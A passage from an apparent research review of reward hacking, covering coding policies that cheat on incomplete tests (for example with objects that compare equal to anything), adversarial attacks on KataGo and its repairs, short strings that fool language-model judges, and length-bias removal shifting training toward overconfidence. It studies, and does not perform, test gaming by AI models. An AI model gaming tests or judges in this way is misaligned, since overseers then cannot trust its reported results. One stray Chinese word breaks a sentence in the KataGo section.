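The clearest example involves self-driving cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was to minimize average journey time, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above the size threshold stopped the cars on the slip road, so they never finished their journeys. Average speed still rose, because the cars on the motorway outnumbered the stopped ones and could keep moving quickly. The networks were tiny by modern standards, and one with a single hidden layer of four units still earned an acceptable true reward.

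In the epidemic, the proxy did not include the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public would have seen no obvious reason for the strict rules.

The other kinds of ability had less consistent effects. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. More precise control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same, and more testing for infection lowered the true reward slightly. Extra ability was sometimes harmless or useful. When the proxy in Riverraid rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true reward.

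### Later evidence from language models

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar pattern in programming. They rewarded policies for passing an incomplete set of automated tests. A policy could cheat by, for example, returning an object programmed to count as equal to anything, which would match whatever output the test expected. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8% of its answers, one with 7 billion in 48% and one with 14 billion in 65%.

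Beigi and colleagues describe this as threshold-like, although three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold. The comparison between the two larger models is also uncertain because they may differ in tuning as well as size. The 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned, but another score reported for the 7-billion-parameter model matches the one reported for its base version. The jump from 8% to 48% is harder to dismiss.

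They also tracked how well the 14-billion-parameter model could explain a fixed set of example programs as it trained. Its assessments of whether a program was correct improved first, at around step 27. Its predictions of what the tests would accept improved at around step 47, and its explanations of how a wrong program could pass at around step 103. Frequent cheating began only at about step 164, about 60 steps after the model could explain the exploits.

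When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model's training to a complete set of tests, cheating fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well. After 80 steps they restored the incomplete tests, and cheating was frequent again within 22 steps. Training had suppressed the behaviour without removing the ability. Models with the ability also use it to different extents. In their comparison of model families, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest at explaining the exploits but cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models.

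In other comparisons, more capable models hack less. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding agents' scores on visible tests and on hidden ones. Strong and weak models (as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge) did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the stronger models had smaller gaps. No model had a gap of zero. The larger image-and-text policies in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* also hacked less than the smaller ones.

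These findings are compatible with those of Beigi and colleagues, because ability helps a policy both to find exploits and to do the task properly. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the task is and how much skill the exploit needs. More skill may increase cheating when a model can't solve a problem but can write a class that defeats the tests, and should reduce it when the model can write a good program that passes both the visible and hidden tests.

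### Absolute ability and relative advantage

"Capable enough to exploit the evaluator" could mean that the policy has the *absolute ability* to produce a particular exploit often enough for training to reinforce it, or that it has a *relative advantage*, meaning it is more skilled than the evaluator. The experiments above are much better evidence that a policy needs the absolute ability than that it needs the relative advantage.

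Pan and colleagues used formulas as evaluators, and Beigi and colleagues used a set of tests. A formula for average speed can't drive a car, so it makes little sense to ask whether a policy drives better than the formula. Only the larger policies found certain exploits, though the evaluator stayed the same, which suggests that those exploits required some absolute level of ability. So a threshold in policy size is not enough to support the gap account. The same caution applies to Raychev and colleagues' experiment, in which larger story-writing policies peaked earlier.

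The brace that fooled a 35-billion-parameter judge is the reverse case. The policy was at a large disadvantage, but it only needed to be able to produce the exploit.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, provide some evidence about how a policy's size affects when it starts cheating. They collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters could cheat on programming problems, in most runs by writing the function that tested their own code. They defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half its answers. They then built a simulator that tracks how often a policy solves, cheats on or fails each problem, and how each reward changes those rates.

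After being fitted to 10 runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the larger model's median onset under eight training set-ups with an average error of 11%. The average is about 13% without one set-up that had an error of exactly zero, probably because cheating never became dominant in it. The only information the simulator was given about the larger model was its rates of solving, cheating and failing before training. If size had some further large effect on how fast hacking spreads, these predictions should have been worse. However, the result covers only one family of models and one loophole.

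Deng and colleagues also show that a policy's ability to cheat, measured by its starting rate, doesn't determine when the onset comes. Policies that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach it. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing. More answers per problem could bring the onset forward, presumably because they gave the policy more chances to find the exploit. Starting with the easy problems also brought it forward. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the cheating, which would agree with what Lyu and colleagues found.

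A defender of the gap account could reasonably reply that some exploits are wrong arguments that look right. A more skilled judge should catch the cruder ones, so the policy would need more absolute ability to write subtler errors. This seems plausible for that kind of exploit, but Wang's stronger policy generally didn't fool its judges sooner, even though most of the errors in his study were ordinary mathematical ones. One could test the reply by planting the same exploit at the same rate in policies of different skill and training them all against one judge. If the more skilled policies still exploited the judge sooner, their advantage over it might matter in its own right, although they might also just learn faster.

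## Whether repaired evaluators have fewer weaknesses or different ones

A developer can repair an exploited evaluator, for example by training it on examples of the exploit. The old exploit then usually stops working, but this is weak evidence that the evaluator is safer, because the next policy can learn any other exploit that still earns a reward.

A better test uses a *fresh attacker*, a policy newly trained against the repaired evaluator with the same budget as the policy that exploited the original. If the fresh attacker gains less, the evaluator has become less exploitable, at least by attackers with that budget. If it gains as much through a different error, the evaluator is just as exploitable but has a different weakness. If it gains as much through a variant of the old error, the repair was too narrow. In Go, the gain is the attacker's win rate. For a language-model evaluator, it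 is the reward given to answers that a trusted reference rejects.

Few experiments meet this standard exactly. To save compute, researchers often continue training an attacker that has already learned the old exploit, which biases it toward variants of that exploit over new ones.

### KataGo's first two repairs

The rule against passing early stopped the pass-adversary completely. KataGo lost little ordinary strength, since the defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the undefended one when both used 2,048 visits. But the next attacker that Wang and colleagues trained learned the cyclic attack, so the defended version was still vulnerable, though to a different attack.

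The second weakness was harder to find. The pass-adversary needed 20.4 GPU-days to beat KataGo without search. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, reports that the run that led to the cyclic attack needed 164 GPU-days to do the same, with a network that did not yet use rings. The two runs had different curricula, so the eightfold difference is only a rough measure of how much the repair helped.

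KataGo had both weaknesses before the repair, and the passing rule removed the one that was easier to find. When KataGo uses 4,096 visits, the cyclic attack, which exploits the other weakness, wins 95.7% of games with the rule and 97.3% without it.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the old cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits, and about 6% against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games against KataGo with 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way.

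The original attacker, starting from random weights, needed about 1,200 GPU-days to win 94% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits. After the repair, a similar amount of compute produced half that win rate, even though the attacker had already had some training. That is about 13 GPU-days per percentage point before the repair and 25 after it, or 72 counting the attacker's earlier training. This suggests that the weakness shrank, although the repaired network was also larger and had trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

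### Later attacks on KataGo

KataGo's developers kept training it on ring positions and added new ones that online players had found, until such positions made up a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. Tseng and colleagues attacked the versions from December 2023 and May 2024. In the table below, "further training" excludes the training of the network that each attacker started from.

| KataGo version | Attacker's starting point | Further training (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate |
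|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before ring training | Random weights | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | Cyclic-adversary | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 |
| December 2023 | May 2023 attacker | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | Early network that did not use rings | 1,701 | 91% at 512 |
| May 2024 | May 2023 attacker | 293 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

The May 2024 attack on KataGo's ring weakness took the least compute of the renewed attacks and did better than the earlier ones, even though the developers had by then added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. If the weakness had kept shrinking, each renewed attack should have taken more compute than the last. One reason for the下降 may be that the May 2024 attack used a coarser curriculum than another attacker that also started from the May 2023 network. The compute an attack needs depends on the attacker's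 training method as well as on the victim, so the apparent benefit of the 2022 repair may partly reflect an inefficient attack.

The attacker that started from an early network comes closest to a fresh attacker, and it learned a new attack. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack works less well against deeper search, but Tseng and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

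The December version of KataGo therefore had at least two exploitable weaknesses, one old and one newly discovered. Neither would trouble a human amateur. A player can defeat the ring attacks by capturing the attacker's small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo had trained on many examples of rings but had not learned this general defense.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

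Tseng and colleagues also repaired KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. KataGo played the attacker in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest.

Each repair worked against the attack it targeted. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, since its training data still included games against them. But the final attacker won 59% of its games against the final KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. All nine attackers captured rings of stones, and the differences in the rings' size and position look minor to a person.

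Later attackers generally beat the earlier versions of KataGo too, so the attack variants they used already worked before the repairs. These variants were found because the repairs blocked easier ones.

To check the result, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker from the early network that did not use rings, with no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. After 1,401 GPU-days, it won 81% of games against 512 visits but only 4% against 4,096. The original attacker had won 94% against 4,096 visits on a slightly smaller budget, so the weakness had shrunk at 4,096 visits for an attacker with this budget. It had not shrunk when KataGo searched little, since the new attacker passed a 60% win rate against 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the original KataGo.

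The separate attacker also ended up using rings, so the weakness was still the same one. The repairs also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

The team's third defence was to change the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, in which distant points can influence each other directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans. The original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 visits. After about 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% against the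 program at 65,536 visits. The weakness must therefore have some other cause, and the team suspects self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that reason as it does. They also describe concurrent work on a hybrid of the two network types, which was more robust against a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

They conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Finding the attacks takes more compute than repairing the program, 18 times as much over the nine rounds.

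### Hardening a judge against trick answers

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, ran something close to the fresh-attacker test on a language-model judge. They built an automated search for short, natural-looking strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer, then fine-tuned judges to reject them. They tested one judge, Qwen3-30B, on a separate set of strings found using other model families. The share of questions on which at least one of these strings worked fell from 98.3% before fine-tuning to 0.4% after. When they ran the search again on the fine-tuned judge, none of the 807 new candidates worked.

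They then trained 0.5-billion-parameter policies against the original and hardened judges, without showing the policies any of the strings. They did ten runs per judge on each of two sets of maths problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K. Each MATH run produced 8,000 answers.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K runs with at least 200 false positives | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
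| Average false positives per MATH run | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted MATH answers that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% |

This is good evidence that the repair reduced the judge's weaknesses, because both sets of policies had the same budget and the second set found no replacement exploit. The repair also worked on cases outside its training examples. About 88% of the original judge's false positives were empty answers, which Li and colleagues say the search had not covered. The hardened judge accepted 74 empty answers across its 20 runs, while the original accepted 11,594.

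However, the budget of 8,000 answers would probably reveal only errors that a policy finds easily, because Liu and colleagues' policy wrote more than 700,000 answers before its reward rose steeply. The comparison also used only one size of policy.

### Repairs that made a judge easier to fool

Results for a second judge, Omni-Judge, show that success against the old exploit can be misleading. Li and colleagues hardened it with different selections from the same 265 strings, which they sorted into nine kinds by form. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string fooled the judge, first for strings from the family of models used in hardening and then for strings from other families.

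| Strings used in hardening | Same family | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| 10, covering all nine kinds | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| The 10 that worked on the most questions | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| 50, mostly of two kinds | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| All 265, in their original proportions | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| All 265, with each kind given equal weight | 0.2% | 10.0% |

All five repairs nearly eliminated the attacks they targeted, but two made the judge more than three times as easy to fool with strings from other families. The variety of the training examples seems to have mattered more than their number, although Li and colleagues trained only one judge for each selection of 10 or 50 strings.

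These figures come from fixed strings, not from new attackers. Li and colleagues trained policies against versions of Omni-Judge, but the policies didn't find its remaining weakness even in the unrepaired version, so these runs can't be used to compare the repairs. For the judge with the last repair in the table, a search of its own predictions found nothing that worked, but 3,954 new strings collected by searching two other models fooled it on 12.3% of questions. One unsuccessful attack is weak evidence that a judge has no weaknesses left.

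They also tested the judge that Zhao and colleagues had trained to reject nearly empty answers. Zhao's ten answers fooled it on almost no questions, while the new strings fooled it on 2% to 10%, depending on the test set. The new strings fooled an ordinary Qwen2.5 judge of the same size on 79% to nearly 100%. The difference probably overstates the benefit of the repair, because the search had targeted the ordinary judge directly, whereas the repaired judge was tested on strings found using other models.

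### A more accurate judge that was easier to hack

General improvements to a judge can also introduce weaknesses. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognize more of the correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After fine-tuning, it recognized 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

New 7-billion-parameter policies were trained against the original judge and its fine-tuned version, with a rule-based checker grading first in both cases. The policy trained with the original judge averaged 57.3% on maths benchmarks and showed no sign of hacking. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped after about 450 iterations while a separate reward from GPT-4o fell steeply. That policy's best benchmark average was 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% achieved with the rule-based checker alone.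 The new policy therefore exploited the fine-tuned judge more than the original.

Tests with fixed trick answers would not have predicted this reliably. The policy's main exploits were lone symbols and long passages of meaningless text. In Huang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning had raised the judge's acceptance of lone symbols only from 23.6% to 29.5%, and had roughly halved its acceptance of meaningless text, from 20.8% to 10.6%.

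Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge. Chance is another possible explanation, since Lyu and colleagues' smaller policy did exploit the original judge in one run.

xVerify, a different fine-tuned judge with 3 billion parameters, rarely accepted the trick answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. xVerify gives its verdict directly, and they argue that a judge that writes out its reasoning first offers more text for a trick answer to influence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges that Li and colleagues easily fooled also answered in a single word. The way xVerify was fine-tuned probably matters too.

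### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often repair a reward model by removing a known bias. Many reward models favour long answers, for example, so a developer may subtract a penalty for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can redirect training towards another bias.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with four runs using no length penalty and four runs at each of two penalty strengths. Each run trained a new policy from the same starting model, so the experiment meets the fresh-attacker standard. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the stronger penalty.

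| | No penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have called the repair a success.

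The mechanism depends on how features of the policy's answers vary together. Suppose length and confidence follow normal distributions, each measured in standard deviations, with correlation ρ among the answers that the policy writes before training. The reward model adds a points per unit of length and b points per unit of confidence, and the developer applies a KL penalty of strength c. The policy that maximizes this objective has an average confidence that is higher than at the start by

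(b + ρa)/c.

Removing the length bias sets a to zero, so average confidence changes by −ρa/c. If long answers tend to hedge more, ρ is negative and confidence goes up. With a = b = c = 1 and ρ = −0.5, the rise in confidence during training doubles from 0.5 to 1. If ρ is zero, removing the length bias doesn't affect confidence.

The reward for confidence, b, is the same before and after the repair, so that weakness was already there, as with KataGo's passing rule. The reward for length had limited its effect by favoring longer answers, which were less confident.

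Standard audits can miss the problem because they score a fixed collection of answers, where ρ may be quite different from its value for the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that four policies with different starting points can use the same repaired reward model and have identical audit results, yet end up with different outcomes: a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection that makes answers worse. No score calculated from the audit answers can distinguish these cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

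The proof shows that audits can fail in this way, but not that they usually do. The cause of the lower accuracy in the training experiment is also somewhat uncertain. Short answers leave less room to work out a fact, so brevity itself may have caused part of the drop, and the rise in confidence was small.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published methods for removing length bias. They used the repaired reward models to choose among sampled answers. One method reduced the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers on a general set of requests, and all five favoured longer ones on maths problems. The other method still improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models, so removing a single bias can work.

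A survey of 30 published works on bias removal found that none reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. It recommends comparing the answers of policies trained before and after a repair, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This check also requires some measure of true quality, which developers lack on open-ended tasks.

### Failures that the rubric leaves out

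By the fresh-attacker test, the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric study had smaller weaknesses than the weaker judge, rather than different ones. New policies trained with the stronger judge earned far less undeserved credit, and they earned it through the same kinds of error. But the study compared two different models rather than repairing one, and it had only one run for each judge and subject.

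The rubric's own weaknesses remained. After training with the stronger judge on medical questions, the three reference judges preferred the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the old ones on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. A policy could therefore gain credit by adding material and lose little if that material was wrong or irrelevant.

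The stronger judge still reduced the decline in overall quality during training, as rated by judges without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. Removing the rest of the decline would require changing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults or updating the rubric during training, though they did neither in their experiment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites both as approaches that can help.

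### Retraining the evaluator as the policy changes

Each of these language-model experiments tested a single repair or replacement, but a developer can instead retrain the reward model repeatedly on the policy's latest answers. Under Gao and colleagues' untested formula for this, each extra round would help less than the one before. A second round would add 0.69βd to the final gold reward, and a ninth would add only 0.12βd.

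The nine rounds with KataGo are more direct evidence about repeated repair, and they also suggest that it helps without removing every weakness. Two differences make this result hard to apply to language models. Finding new attacks took most of the compute in Go, while in RLHF the policy's ordinary training already finds them. But every game of Go ends with a correct result that KataGo can learn from. A reward model needs people or other models to label the policy's new answers, and a policy that has learned to fool the reward model may fool them too.

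Lamparth and colleagues point out that if a developer checks each repair only on a fixed set of answers, one round of repair may shift training towards a new bias that the next round has to correct.
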